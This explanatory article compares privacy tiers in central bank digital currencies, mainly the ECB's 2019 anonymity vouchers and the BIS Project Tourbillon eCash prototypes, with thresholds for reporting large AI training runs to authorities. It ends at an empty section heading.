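# Tiered anonymity in central bank digital currencies as a model for reporting AI training runs

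## Payment privacy, central bank money and the question for AI training

Tiered anonymity is a rule that gives some transactions more privacy than others, depending on their size, the channel they pass through or the role of the party. Central banks and cryptographers have explored it for digital cash, where an authority wants to know about a few large payments but has no good reason to watch people buy groceries. Governments that want to know who is training the most powerful AI models face a similar problem. They are interested in a few very large computing jobs, which run on the same kinds of rented chips as many small jobs whose owners have ordinary reasons to keep their work private. Whether the payment designs could help with computing depends on how they work, so they are described first.

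### Central bank money and the firms in between

A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is electronic money, in the national currency, that is a direct claim on the central bank. A bank account balance, by contrast, is a claim on a commercial bank, which can fail. Banknotes are central bank money, and a CBDC would be their electronic counterpart. A retail CBDC is open to the general public, while a wholesale one serves only banks and other financial institutions. The privacy debate concerns the retail kind. *Project Tourbillon* (2023), the final report on a prototype from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, reports that eleven countries had issued a CBDC by November 2023. They included Nigeria, Jamaica and the Bahamas, and China was running trials in several large cities.

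BIS's *CBDCs* (2021) argues against having a central bank open an account for every citizen. The central bank would have to open the accounts, serve customers and police illicit payments, which private firms do now. It would probably innovate less than they do, and if enough deposits moved to it, it might have to decide who gets loans. The usual proposal is therefore a two-tier system in which the central bank issues the money and runs the core infrastructure, and intermediaries (banks and payment firms) deal with the public.

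How much the central bank sees is a separate choice. In what BIS calls a hybrid design, intermediaries sign up customers and handle payments, but the central bank also records every customer's balance so that it can step in if an intermediary collapses. In an intermediated design, it records only the total that each firm holds for its customers, and the details stay with the firm. This keeps personal data out of a single central bank database but requires more supervision, since someone has to check that the totals match what customers own.

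In *Mapping the Privacy Landscape for Central Bank Digital Currencies*, Auer, Böhme and colleagues see a case, on privacy grounds alone, for the central bank rather than the private tier to keep payment records. They note that banks and payment processors can make money from those records, whereas a central bank ideally has no such motive.

### Why payment law asks for names

Anti-money-laundering (AML) law works by deterrence. A launderer weighs the expected profit against the chance of detection and the penalty, and anonymous payments make detection less likely. *From cash to crypto* (Minto, Kosse and colleagues, 2026) explains why AML duties fall mainly on intermediaries. A bank handling a transfer can screen customers, monitor the flow of money and report suspicious activity, while a criminal payer and payee have little reason to report themselves.

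The European Union's first AML directive, in 1991, required firms to identify their clients, monitor transactions, keep records of them and report suspicious ones. Later laws cover more firms and require stricter checks, but they still build on those duties. The duty to identify clients is now called know-your-customer (KYC), and it requires a firm to verify who a customer is before or while serving them. *Central bank digital currencies* (2024), by seven central banks and the BIS, notes that firms generally have to keep their records for a minimum period, such as five years, and must report some transactions simply because they exceed a set amount.

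These checks affect honest customers too, because a bank cannot identify launderers without examining everyone to some extent. Minto and colleagues mention people who buy medicine, give to a political party or pay for something legal that their neighbours would disapprove of. When the European Central Bank consulted the public on a digital euro, 43% of respondents ranked privacy as the most important feature, against 18% for security. People who care that much about privacy may move to the means of payment with the fewest checks, and so may criminals. Minto and colleagues call the criminals' move a waterbed effect, because pressing down in one place makes the water rise in another. A privacy tier is partly an attempt to give honest customers privacy without giving criminals the same protection.

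### Anonymous, pseudonymous and confidential payments

A payment is anonymous when nobody can identify who made it, and cash is the standard example. It is pseudonymous when the payer appears under an identifier that someone may be able to link to a person. Bitcoin, for example, has a public record of what each address has sent and received, so anyone who links an address to a name can see that address's whole history. A payment is confidential when a few trusted parties know who made it and keep the information to themselves, as banks and card companies do with a card payment.

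Senn, Judmayer and colleagues (2026) compare 36 payment designs in *Systematization of Knowledge* and stress that privacy can't be judged from a single transaction, because information accumulates. A set of payments that began as anonymous can become pseudonymous once an observer has enough of them to see which ones belong together.

The level of privacy also depends on who can see the data. The 2021 BIS chapter rejects full anonymity as an invitation to crime and recommends anonymity towards particular parties. A design could keep payment data from shops, payment firms or the central bank and still give the police access in exceptional cases, much as bank secrecy laws do today. Calling a user "private" therefore means little without specifying who cannot see the data. This distinction matters for computing because a company that rents chips from a cloud provider has an account, a contract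 and a bill, so its starting position is closer to a card payment than to cash. A rule that exempted small users from government reporting would keep them confidential, but making them anonymous to the provider as well would be much more ambitious.

### Three ways to draw a tier

The most familiar kind of tiering is by payment amount. Small cash payments are anonymous mostly because checking them would be impractical, while large ones trigger identity checks. The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering (AML) regulation also caps cash payments for goods and services at €10,000. Digital currencies can also be tiered by amount. The European Central Bank's 2019 prototype, for example, gave users a limited supply of vouchers for making payments without an AML check. Auer and colleagues found at least nine CBDC projects exploring privacy below some threshold.

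An amount tier can limit each payment or what one person spends over a month. A system can enforce the first limit without identifying the payer, but anyone can get round it by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. The monthly limit is harder to dodge, but the system has to recognise the person spending. Senn and colleagues say that limits on individual users work only if a central process enrols users and stops them from enrolling again under another name. So even a system that hides small spenders has to check at enrolment that each of them is one real person. In the BIS's Tourbillon prototype, too, a bank carries out KYC checks on both consumers and merchants before either can use the app.

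Tiers can also depend on the payment channel. The draft law for the digital euro separates online payments, which pass through a payment firm with the usual AML duties, from offline payments, which move directly between two devices held close together. With offline payments, the firm sees money going onto and coming off a device, but not what the owner does with it in between. Having to meet in person makes this channel less useful to criminals, but Minto and colleagues still rate it as potentially riskier than cash because electronic money weighs nothing. Partly for that reason, the draft limits how much a device can hold and how much it can pay at once, so the channel tier also contains an amount tier.

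The last approach bases anonymity on each party's role in the payment. Tourbillon hides the payer from everyone, including the merchant and the banks, but the merchant's bank knows who received the money. A bookshop therefore cannot hide its sales, even though its customers are anonymous. A role tier treats payers of €5 and €500 alike unless the designer adds a limit. The approach depends on the assumption that watching one side of the transaction is enough to catch most of the wrongdoing that matters.

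### An identified route, or an identity unsealed later

What happens to transactions above a limit is a separate question from where the limit is set. Under the EU cash limit, a person can still spend €15,000 on a car, but must use a bank transfer or another method involving an intermediary that knows the customer's identity from the start. A cash payment below the limit may leave no central record.

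Under conditional unmasking, by contrast, the system records the payer's identity every time, but in sealed form, and somebody opens the seal if a stated condition is met. In the designs that Senn and colleagues reviewed, this generally means encrypting the sensitive data so that an authorised party can decrypt it for an investigation. The designer can split the power to decrypt among several bodies so that none can act alone, and can make each decryption leave a trace that the affected user or an auditor can detect. Without such a trace, users have to trust the authority to decrypt only what it should.

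Senn and colleagues relate these mechanisms to a broader distinction between preventing misuse through limits that the system enforces and detecting it afterwards with a credible threat of punishment. PEReDi, a 2022 design in their survey, combines the two by enforcing limits on users and allowing an authority to revoke their privacy.

The choice affects everyone below the line. With an identified route, there is no sealed file on small users for a later government to open or a thief to steal along with the keys. With conditional unmasking there is, and their privacy lasts only as long as the keys stay secure and the institutions holding them stay trustworthy. Investigators object to the identified route because no court order can recover a small payer's name if nobody recorded it. Auer and colleagues call a fixed threshold "much too rigid". Their example is a $20 payment at a petrol station,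 which is worthless in a tax case but vital when the payer is a suspected kidnapper on the run.

The second objection from Auer and colleagues concerns rules that a machine applies. If software decides when to lift someone's privacy, the designers must fix the conditions when the data is sealed, and criminals can read those conditions and plan around them. For example, they can divide a large payment into many that each fall below the limit, which is known as structuring or smurfing. Auer and colleagues direct this objection at automatic unmasking, but it applies at least as strongly to an identified route, which also depends on a published number. Discretion could help. If a judge may order sealed records opened for reasons nobody listed in advance, an investigator who discovers the split can go back and piece the large payment together. Auer and colleagues favour a system of this general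 kind, which they call soft privacy, and accept that it requires trust in the people with access. A privacy campaigner could fairly reply that the existing banking system already works this way.

### Training runs and the thresholds that identify them

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on large amounts of data. One such effort, from start to finish, is a training run. The usual measure of its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed.) A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second completes about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in a week. Ten thousand such chips running for a hundred days complete about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, more than a hundred thousand times as much. Real chips fall short of their top speed,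 but the gap between an ordinary customer and the developer of a leading model is wide enough that a rule can cover the developer without covering the customer.

Many developers rent their chips from a compute provider, usually a cloud company. A reporting threshold is an amount of training compute above which the developer, the provider or both must tell an authority about the run. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that US providers verify the identity of customers above such a threshold, with banking as their model. They observed that providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into FLOP without looking at a customer's code or data. They also wanted the threshold high, because a scheme that captured every AI model would burden industry and collect too much information to be useful.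 *Compute Monitoring*, a US law review note, makes a related distinction, treating the reporting of objective figures such as training duration as constitutionally acceptable and more invasive disclosure as a problem.

Egan and Heim come closest to the comparison made in the following sections, but their proposal does not draw on CBDCs or their privacy tiers. It takes KYC from banking and protects small customers by leaving them outside the scheme. No publication appears to have applied CBDC privacy tiers to computing. Doing so here is therefore new analysis by analogy, which none of the central banks or payment researchers cited has proposed or endorsed.

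This kind of analogy is easy to overstate. A fair test is to take each design choice separately (the voucher allowance, the hidden payer, the separate channel, the sealed identity), establish what makes it work for money, and then ask whether computing has an equivalent. A "hidden" developer might be easy to guess, because only a handful of firms train the largest models, whereas there are millions of payers. A threshold in FLOP also has its own version of the petrol-station payment. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models need little compute and still raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. These models could not be identified by the size of the training run alone.

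## The European Central Bank's 2019 anonymity vouchers

On 17 December 2019 the European Central Bank (ECB) published *Exploring anonymity in central bank digital currencies*, which describes a working prototype of tiered anonymity. Each user gets a limited allowance for private payments, and any payment the allowance does not cover goes to an authority for an anti-money-laundering (AML) check. The prototype came from EUROchain, which The Global Treasurer's *ECB explores anonymity in CBDC transactions* (2020) calls the first research collaboration on distributed ledgers among a large group of central banks. A distributed ledger is a transaction record that several organisations keep jointly, in place of one central database. The software company R3 and the consulting firm Accenture helped build the prototype on Corda, R3's ledger platform.

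### The four nodes and the notary

The Block's *ECB builds proof-of-concept for anonymous transactions using central bank-backed digital currency* lists four parties: the central bank, two intermediaries and an AML authority. Each runs a node, a computer connected to the shared ledger. As in the usual two-tier system, the intermediaries rather than the central bank deal with the public. They also keep the ledger's records. Users appear on the network under pseudonyms, but each user's intermediary knows who they are.

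According to Ledger Insights, a trade news site, the AML authority issues the vouchers, checks larger payments and rejects transfers to banned users. In ordinary AML practice, banks do most of the checking. The change makes sense because a bank in the prototype cannot see who is on the other side of a payment, so another body has to screen that person when a check is due.

Corda also relies on a notary, a service that stops people from spending the same money twice. Every transaction uses up existing ownership records and creates new ones. If Alice pays Bob, the record that she owns those units is used up and a new record names Bob's pseudonym as the owner. Before the payment becomes final, the notary checks that no earlier transaction used up Alice's record, and then signs. It can do this from the record's reference number alone. Corda supports notaries that see little else, as well as notaries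 that inspect the whole transaction. The notary plays no part in deciding whether a payment is suspicious.

### How the allowance works

An anonymity voucher is a permit to send one unit of currency anonymously, and has no value as money. According to CoinDesk's *'Anonymity Vouchers' Could Bring Limited Privacy to CBDCs* (2019), the AML authority issues free vouchers to all account holders at regular intervals, whatever their balances. Vouchers expire, and users cannot transfer them to one another.

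Giving every user the same number of vouchers is fair and also protects privacy. If the allowance rose with a user's balance, the AML authority would have to know the balance to issue the vouchers, and the number of vouchers would be a clue to the user's wealth. With a flat allowance, the authority needs only a list of users.

Expiry stops users from saving up vouchers. Someone who received 150 vouchers a month and could keep them for a year could hide a single payment of 1,800 units. The ban on transfers stops a launderer from buying the allowances of neighbours who don't mind being checked. *The Eurosystem's analysis of privacy-enhancing techniques in central bank digital currencies*, an annex the ECB published in April 2021, returned to the prototype and gave the purpose of the cap, which both rules serve. The cap covers all of a user's private payments in a period, so users cannot get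 round it by splitting a large payment into small ones.

How much a user can spend privately depends on the length of the allowance period, and accounts of the prototype differ on this. Ledger Insights gives €150 a day as an example, while The Block refers to a monthly allocation. A limit of €150 a day would allow almost €55,000 of private spending a year, compared with €1,800 at €150 a month. The software would be the same in either case, so the period is a policy choice. It determines whether the vouchers cover only purchases such as groceries or the spending of a fair-sized business.

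Like any limit on individual users, the cap works only if nobody can enrol twice, so the intermediaries still have to identify everyone at enrolment. The ECB's vouchers reduce what others learn about these identified users' payments. The Bahamas instead relaxed the identity check for basic wallets when it launched its Sand Dollar in October 2020. *Retail Central Bank Digital Currencies (CBDC), Disintermediation and Financial Privacy* (2022) reports that a basic wallet requires no official identity document but can hold only $500 and move $1,500 a month.

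### Two payments from one allowance

Suppose Alice has a monthly allowance of 150 vouchers. She uses one intermediary and Bob uses the other. She wants to pay him 40 units.

Alice sends the instruction to her intermediary, whose software decides which route the payment takes, as Ledger Insights explains. She has enough vouchers, so 40 of them go with the payment and the AML authority is not involved. Bob's intermediary checks that the units are valid, the notary confirms that nobody has already spent them, and Bob receives the 40 units. Alice has 110 vouchers left.

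Later in the month, Alice wants to pay Bob 130 but has only 110 vouchers left, so she cannot send the payment anonymously. It goes to the AML authority, which looks at who is paying whom and approves or rejects the transfer. If the authority approves, the payment continues through the intermediaries and the notary as before. Alice has no reason to use vouchers on a payment the authority has examined, so she would still have all 110 for other purchases until they expire.

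As CoinDesk describes the rule, vouchers must cover the full amount of a payment, so a single payment cannot be 110 units private and 20 units checked. The voucher rule alone would not stop Alice from splitting the payment in two, with 110 covered by vouchers and 20 going through the AML authority. She would gain little, though, because her private spending for the month would total 150, which the rule already allows.

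The table shows what each party learns on the two routes.

| Party | Enough vouchers (40 units) | Too few vouchers (130 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's intermediary | Alice's identity and the amount, but not who Bob is | The same |
| Bob's intermediary | Bob's identity and the amount, but not who Alice is; earlier transfers of the same units, under pseudonyms | The same |
| AML authority | Nothing about the payment | Alice, Bob and the amount |
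| Central bank | No names; the pseudonymous history of any units it later takes back | The same |
| Bob | The amount, and whatever he knows about Alice from dealing with her | The same |

According to a sentence from the ECB paper quoted in Modern Consensus' *Rationing Privacy*, the compliance procedure hides a user's identity and payment history from the central bank and from every intermediary except the one the user chose. A large payment therefore exposes Alice to the specialised AML authority but doesn't change what anyone else sees.

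Alice's intermediary knows who she is on both routes, but it does not know Bob's name. The ECB argues in its annex that this prevents the intermediary from working out what a small payment was for. A bank that sees 40 units leave Alice's account cannot tell whether they went to a pharmacy or a political party. This would be harder to guarantee if Alice and Bob had the same bank, since that bank would know the people behind both pseudonyms. In a country where a few large banks hold most of the accounts, many payments would presumably be between customers of the same bank.

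The prototype has no procedure for unmasking a voucher payment afterwards, and it does not store a sealed copy of the identities for a judge to open. According to the ECB's annex, past payments are impossible to track, which seems right for any one party acting alone. However, one intermediary has a record of Alice sending 40 units, and the other has a record of Bob receiving them in the same ledger transaction. An investigator who could compel both to hand over their records could probably reconstruct the payment. The vouchers keep private payments out of routine checks but would offer less protection against a targeted investigation.

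The vouchers may also reveal something about the spending they are meant to hide. CoinDesk quotes the ECB as saying that they enforce the limit without any record of how much a user has spent. But if the software uses vouchers whenever a user has enough, then when Alice's payment of 130 reaches the AML authority, the authority knows that she has fewer than 130 of the month's 150 vouchers left and so has spent more than 20 units privately. This leak is small, and it disappears if users can choose the checked route for payments that their vouchers would have covered.

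### Transaction histories and other gaps

The ECB paper itself identifies a more serious privacy problem. Before Bob's intermediary accepts the units, it has to verify that they are genuine, and on Corda it does this by examining every transfer since they were issued. It therefore sees payments between people who are not its customers. These people appear under pseudonyms, but a long enough chain of payments can show who deals with whom.

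The paper's suggested remedy is "chain snipping". The central bank would regularly take back all units in circulation and issue new ones with no history, so an intermediary would see only the transfers since the last reissue. This protects users from one another's banks, but, as the paper acknowledges, the central bank still receives all the information attached to the units it takes back.

R3, the company that makes Corda, treats this as acceptable and even useful in *Solving CBDC's privacy problem*. It argues that the histories would not contain personal data and that a picture of where money sits could help with monetary policy. R3 would combine chain snipping with key rotation, which regularly changes the cryptographic key that stands for a user on the ledger, so that nobody can connect the user's past payments with later ones. R3 has a commercial interest in the answer, but key rotation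 does address the weak point. If a slip linked Alice's pseudonym to her name, anyone holding the records could identify only the payments she made under that key, rather than her whole history.

The Block reports several other gaps that the ECB acknowledges in its paper. Users cannot see their balances or pay anyone when their intermediary is out of service. The ECB suggests keeping the keys on users' phones or letting another intermediary step in. The prototype also needs a connection to the existing system that banks use to settle payments with each other, more techniques for protecting privacy, and a proper study of whether it can handle a realistic number of payments. Ledger Insights adds a limitation that the paper does not discuss. Users cannot hand money directly to one another, as they can with cash, because every payment goes through an intermediary.

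A prototype with two intermediaries can show that the rule works as software, with both routes operating on the same ledger and the limit holding without a central record of each person's spending. The ECB claimed roughly this much, and only for a simplified environment. The test could not show how the system would behave with thousands of banks, or whether criminals would recruit people to make payments on their behalf, which is the obvious way around a personal cap. To hide 15,000 units with allowances of 150, a launderer would need a hundred willing people, which is difficult but not impossible.

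The design also assumes that small payments are low-risk. Since the AML authority does not see voucher payments, it cannot stop them from reaching a banned person. That person's own intermediary would have to refuse the customer or freeze the account. Terrorist attacks can be cheap, so an allowance too small to matter for tax evasion might still worry the police.

### The objection that vouchers ration privacy

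Modern Consensus, a cryptocurrency publication, ridiculed the proposal. It complained that users would have only as much privacy as an authority chose to issue, enough for a cab ride but not for a car. It also argued that attaching a voucher draws attention to a payment by marking it as one the authorities are not supposed to examine. It concluded that the vouchers only get a payment past the first check and make nobody anonymous, because of what the central bank learns when it takes units back.

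Vouchers would draw attention if only people with something to hide used them. The software could prevent this by attaching vouchers by default to every payment they could cover, so that nearly all small payments carried them. Free and equal allowances help because everybody has vouchers to use. Modern Consensus is partly right about anonymity, since Alice is not anonymous to her own intermediary and the central bank sees her as a pseudonym with a history. But it goes too far in denying that users are even pseudonymous, because the ledger shows only pseudonyms.

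The point about rationing is harder to answer because it is accurate. Whoever sets the allowance can reduce it, and a government under pressure after a terrorist attack could cut it from 150 to 15 without changing the design. The same pressure could lead a government to tighten cash limits, but people who already hold banknotes can keep using them unobserved, whereas vouchers expire and the authority has to keep issuing new ones.

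The American Institute for Economic Research defended the ECB but conceded that sceptics might be right that the anonymity was not genuine. It expected the compromise to displease both privacy advocates, who would see any limit on anonymity as a step towards total surveillance, and law enforcement, who would see any anonymity as helping criminals. It thought both extremes do harm. Bitcoin has made extortion easier, because a ransom no longer requires a traceable bank account or a risky handover of cash. But card payments and online wallets spread personal information among shops, payment processors, card networks, marketers and governments, and hackers can steal it from any of them. People who want to buy something privately online have few good options. Prepaid cards, for instance, have high activation fees.

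AIER also describes a fraud that tests the vouchers. A caller pretending to be a police officer tells the victim to buy a gift card and read out its code, which gives the caller anonymous money. The sums could easily fit within a monthly voucher allowance. Although vouchers hide each party's identity from the other party's bank, the fraudster would need an account, and an intermediary would know who had received the money. The victim could give the payment details to the police, who could take them to the intermediary.

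Vouchers would make electronic payments more private than cards do, but still much closer to card payments than to cash. The Bank of Canada has scored several payment methods on how well they hide each detail from each party, from 0 for no privacy to 3 for the most. Credit and debit cards score 0 for hiding any of these details from the payer's bank or payment firm: the account's owner and balance, and the payer, payee and amount of each transaction. Cash scores 3 almost throughout. The Bank of Canada did not score vouchers, but on the ECB's description they would improve on cards mainly by hiding the payee from the payer's bank, which would still know the customer, the balance and the amount. AIER's defence therefore holds, since the payee's name is often the most revealing detail of a payment.

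### What became of the vouchers

The legal outlook worsened in October 2020, less than a year after the prototype, when the ECB published a report on a possible digital euro. Moneyness' *The ECB's digital euro* (2020), a blog post on the report, notes the ECB's warning that anonymity might have to be "ruled out" because the bank had to comply with regulations that did not allow it in electronic payments. Although the prototype had shown that software could enforce a limit on private payments, the law might still not permit them.

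The ECB's 2021 annex still presents the vouchers as early evidence that monitoring for crime can coexist with some privacy. The Digital Pound Foundation uses them to illustrate a "privacy threshold", one of four levels of privacy that the ECB had considered. By then, the ECB had moved on to other techniques. In 2020, it and the Bank of Japan examined ways to separate the information about the two sides of a payment, to share it only in encrypted form, and to add noise that makes payments hard to link to people. Later experiments tested single-use keys, payments recorded outside the main ledger, and offline payments between devices.

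*Designing a Central Bank Digital Currency with Support for Cash-Like Privacy* (2022), a paper by researchers outside the ECB, describes another way to enforce a spending limit privately. Users keep their own private accounts and send the central bank a zero-knowledge proof with each payment, which shows cryptographically that the payment is within the user's limits and reveals nothing else. The central bank rejects any payment without a valid proof. The design needs neither vouchers nor an intermediary that sees the amounts, but it still has to ensure that each person has only one private account.

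The digital euro design that the ECB and the euro area's national central banks finished preparing in October 2025 contained neither the vouchers nor the Corda ledger. Online payments settle on a central system under pseudonyms, and offline payments between devices have the strongest privacy.

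## Project Tourbillon and one-sided anonymity

Unlike the European Central Bank's vouchers, Project Tourbillon bases anonymity on a person's role in the payment, not on the amount. Someone who pays 10,000 is as anonymous as someone who pays 10, while every payee is identified to their own bank. BIS calls this payer anonymity. Monitoring only the recipients is a more plausible safeguard for shops and their customers than for cloud providers and their customers.

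The BIS's Swiss innovation centre and the Swiss National Bank built two prototypes for Project Tourbillon, and BIS published the results on 29 November 2023. Both prototypes are based on eCash, which the cryptographer David Chaum, an adviser to the project, proposed in 1982. An eCash coin is a small file containing a serial number and the central bank's digital signature, which proves that the coin is genuine. With an ordinary signature, the banks could record the serial number next to the customer's name at withdrawal and recognise the coin when a shop handed it in. Chaum's blind signature prevents this by letting the central bank sign the serial number without seeing it.

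### Signing a coin without seeing it

The BIS compares the method to a notary's embossing stamp. A customer seals a document in an envelope, the notary presses the stamp through the envelope, and the customer takes out a stamped document that the notary has never read.

Tourbillon's standard version does this with RSA, a widely used signature method. *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (Bhardwaj, 2025) explains how RSA works. The signer multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product n together with a second number, e. The signer also keeps a secret number d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To sign a number m, the signer computes m<sup>d</sup> mod n, which is the remainder when m<sup>d</sup> is divided by n. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and confirming that the result mod n is m. Forging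 a signature requires d, and the only known practical way to work out d is to factor n, which is infeasible for ordinary computers when n has hundreds of digits.

Blinding adds a step before the signature and another after it:

1. The customer picks a random number r, computes m × r<sup>e</sup> mod n and sends the result to the central bank.
2. The central bank signs what it receives by raising it to the power d. This turns m into m<sup>d</sup> and r<sup>e</sup> back into r, so the result is m<sup>d</sup> × r mod n.
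3. The customer divides by r and has m<sup>d</sup>, an ordinary signature on m.

For example, let p = 3 and q = 11, so n = 33. If e = 3, then d = 7 works, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. The customer wants a signature on m = 4 and picks r = 2. She computes 4 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 32 and sends 32 to the central bank. The bank computes 32<sup>7</sup> mod 33, which is also 32, and sends it back. She divides by 2 and gets 16. To check the signature, a shop's bank or anyone else computes 16<sup>3</sup> = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. The signature is therefore valid for 4, although the central bank has seen neither 4 nor 16.

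The central bank cannot work backwards from 32 either. A customer with m = 5 and r = 7 would also have sent 32, since 5 × 7<sup>3</sup> = 1,715 leaves the same remainder. Every usable value of m has some r that produces 32, so seeing 32 gives the central bank no evidence about which m the customer used. More computing power would not help. A quantum computer that could factor n could forge coins, but it could not undo the blinding.

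In practice, m is a hash of the serial number. A hash function turns any data into a short fixed-length code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Without hashing, a forger could choose a signature first and then compute the coin it signs. In the toy example, she could pick 2 as the signature and cube it to get a validly signed "8" without involving the central bank. With hashing, she would also need a serial number whose hash is 8, and with numbers of realistic size she could not find one.

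The central bank signs coins without seeing them, so it cannot read their value. It therefore has a separate key pair for each denomination and signs with the key for 8 only when it has been paid 8.

### A wallet of 15 toubies

The first prototype, eCash 1.0, relies on a list of spent coins. Suppose Alice wants to withdraw 15 toubies, the project's invented currency. Her app creates four coins, worth 1, 2, 4 and 8, which she can combine to pay any whole amount up to 15. The app hashes and blinds each coin, then sends the results to her bank.

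Alice's bank sets aside 15 toubies in her deposit account and forwards the blinded coins to the central bank. The central bank deducts 15 from the account that Alice's bank holds with it, signs each coin with the key for its value and sends the coins back. Alice's bank then debits her account, and her app removes the blinding. Her bank knows she withdrew 15 toubies but could not recognise the coins if it saw them again.

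Alice now buys something for 10. The shop's app registers a pending sale at the shop's bank and displays a QR code with the amount, the shop's account and a transaction number. Alice's app scans the code, selects her coins worth 8 and 2, and sends them directly to the shop's bank, which matches them to the sale and forwards them to the central bank. The central bank checks the signatures and looks for the coins on its list of spent coins. If they are not there, it adds them and pays the shop's bank, which credits the shop and tells it the money has arrived.

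Alice has a 1 and a 4 left, so she could pay 1, 4 or 5 but not 2 or 3. Her app fixes this in the background by exchanging the 4 for a 2 and two 1s.

Each coin can be spent only once, so a shop cannot pay a supplier with the coins it receives, as it could with banknotes. It has to return them to the central bank through its own bank. BIS says this rule is meant to stop people from spending a coin twice and to ensure that the shop's bank records the sale. The one-sided design depends on that record, because if coins could pass from hand to hand, a payee could stay hidden by spending them instead of depositing them.

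People who trust each other can get around the rule. A coin is a file, and the mathematics doesn't stop Alice from giving a copy to a friend outside the app. The friend would normally want to redeem it at once, in case Alice spent her own copy first, and doing so would reveal him to his bank. If he trusted her not to, he could keep the coin and spend it later as an anonymous payer. An app that made coins hard to export would discourage this.

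The prototypes cover only purchases from merchants and have no official way for one person to pay another. The merchant app has no wallet, but BIS considers person-to-person payments straightforward to add in principle, since a developer could merge the customer and merchant apps. These payments would be less private than cash because the recipient would have no more anonymity than a merchant. If someone collected money for a colleague's leaving present, her bank would see that she had received a dozen payments.

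### eCash 2.0 and the list of unspent coins

In eCash 1.0 the central bank first sees a coin's serial number when someone spends it. This protects Alice but also helps forgers. A thief with the central bank's private key could sign coins that pass both checks, since their signatures would be valid and they would not be on the spent list. Comparing the totals issued and redeemed would not reveal the forgery quickly, because genuine coins still in people's wallets would hide the surplus. According to BIS, the central bank could detect the forgery only indirectly, by investigating suspiciously large redemptions.

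The second prototype, eCash 2.0, keeps a list of unspent coins instead of spent ones. When Alice withdraws coins, her app also sends the central bank the unblinded hash of each one, which the central bank adds to the list. When a coin comes in, the central bank finds its hash on the list and removes it. A forged coin fails this check even if its signature is valid. The central bank can also see from the list how much money is outstanding, so it would soon notice if a forger added extra entries. Unlike a list of spent coins, this list doesn't grow indefinitely.

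If Alice sent the hashes herself, however, the central bank could link the coins to her. The hashes therefore go through a mix network, another of Chaum's inventions. The network collects hashes from many customers into a batch, and each bank has to admit its own customers' entries. Five computers then take turns decrypting the entries, shuffling them and passing them on. BIS compares this to players who each shuffle a deck of cards out of sight. They can reconstruct the original order only if all of them secretly record their shuffles, so one honest player is enough to prevent it. The network picks a new random team of computers for every batch, which makes it harder to know in advance whom to bribe.

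This protection is weaker than blinding. It hides Alice only among the customers in her batch, who form her anonymity set, so a small batch gives her little cover. Someone who could compare withdrawals and payments over many batches might also match them statistically. Ledger Insights reports that Chaum believes he has a mix network design that addresses such concerns. A quantum computer would be a bigger problem, because it could break the network's encryption and shrink the set to one person. An attacker could record the traffic now and decrypt it years later, whereas recordings of blinded coins would remain useless.

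Central banks would probably favour eCash 2.0, since undetected forgery threatens the currency itself. Another option is to make the signing key harder to steal. *Lattice-based Threshold Blind Signatures* (Faller, Niot and Reichle, 2026) presents a method, designed to withstand quantum computers, for dividing the key among several parties. A thief would then have to break into several institutions, which would reduce the main risk of eCash 1.0 without adding a mix network.

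### Anti-money-laundering checks from the payee's side

Once users have passed the KYC checks at enrolment, the payee's bank is responsible for spotting money laundering, terrorist financing and tax evasion, as it is today, but it does not know who the payers are. It can see that a small café takes 40,000 toubies a day, but not whether the money comes from two thousand customers or from one launderer who controls the café. The payers' banks have some of the missing information because they can see who has made unusually large withdrawals. They see about as much as they do when a customer withdraws cash from a machine.

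This division suits crimes in which the payee is the main suspect, such as extortion or a shop's tax evasion. It works less well when the payer is the suspect, as when a person under sanctions buys from an innocent shop. Conditional unmasking is impossible because Tourbillon keeps no sealed record of payers for a court to open, and eCash 1.0 has nothing to decrypt.

A central bank could also add an amount tier at withdrawal. Alice's bank knows who she is at that point, so it could limit how much she turns into coins each month without seeing what she buys. The prototypes do not include such a limit.

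The unresolved legal problem is the "travel rule" of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. The rule requires firms to collect information about the payer and pass it to the other institutions that handle the payment. BIS acknowledges that the rule may apply to CBDCs and could then conflict with payer anonymity, but it left the legal assessment outside the project. If the rule applied in full, the shop's bank could not comply because it never receives the required information, and Tourbillon would need an exemption or a different design.

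The central bank gets a dashboard that shows, in real time, how much of the currency is in circulation and how fast people are withdrawing and redeeming it. These totals require no personal data because the central bank itself issues and redeems every coin. They could be useful in a crisis, for example if depositors began moving their savings out of banks and into coins. The central bank would see the total rise without knowing who the depositors were.

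### How collusion and timing could identify a payer

One of the project's security requirements was that nobody should be able to link a payment to a withdrawal, even if several parties pooled their data. Yet the threat analysis in the same BIS report describes two ways to make that link.

In one, a supermarket and a bank work together. The supermarket supplies the amount of a purchase, and the bank looks for customers who live nearby and have withdrawn at least that much. Suppose someone spends 93 toubies in a village shop and only four of the bank's customers in the village have made large enough withdrawals. If the payer uses that bank, the anonymity set is at most four, and a few more purchases might narrow it to one. In the other, the customer's bank colludes with the central bank. The customer's bank knows when each customer withdrew coins and in which denominations, and the central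 bank knows when coins are spent. If someone withdraws 10 toubies outside a shop and spends them a minute later, the withdrawal is easy to match to the payment.

Blinding hides only serial numbers, so it cannot prevent payments from being matched to withdrawals by amount and timing. Customers could protect themselves by withdrawing common amounts well before they need them, and an app could do this automatically. But the app cannot help a shopper who presents a loyalty card at the till or walks past a camera with facial recognition.

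Anonymity also makes disputes harder for honest customers. In eCash 1.0, a merchant could claim that a bad connection kept the coins from arriving. Alice would struggle to prove otherwise, because the system gives her no way to show that particular entries on the spent list were her coins.

### What the tests measured

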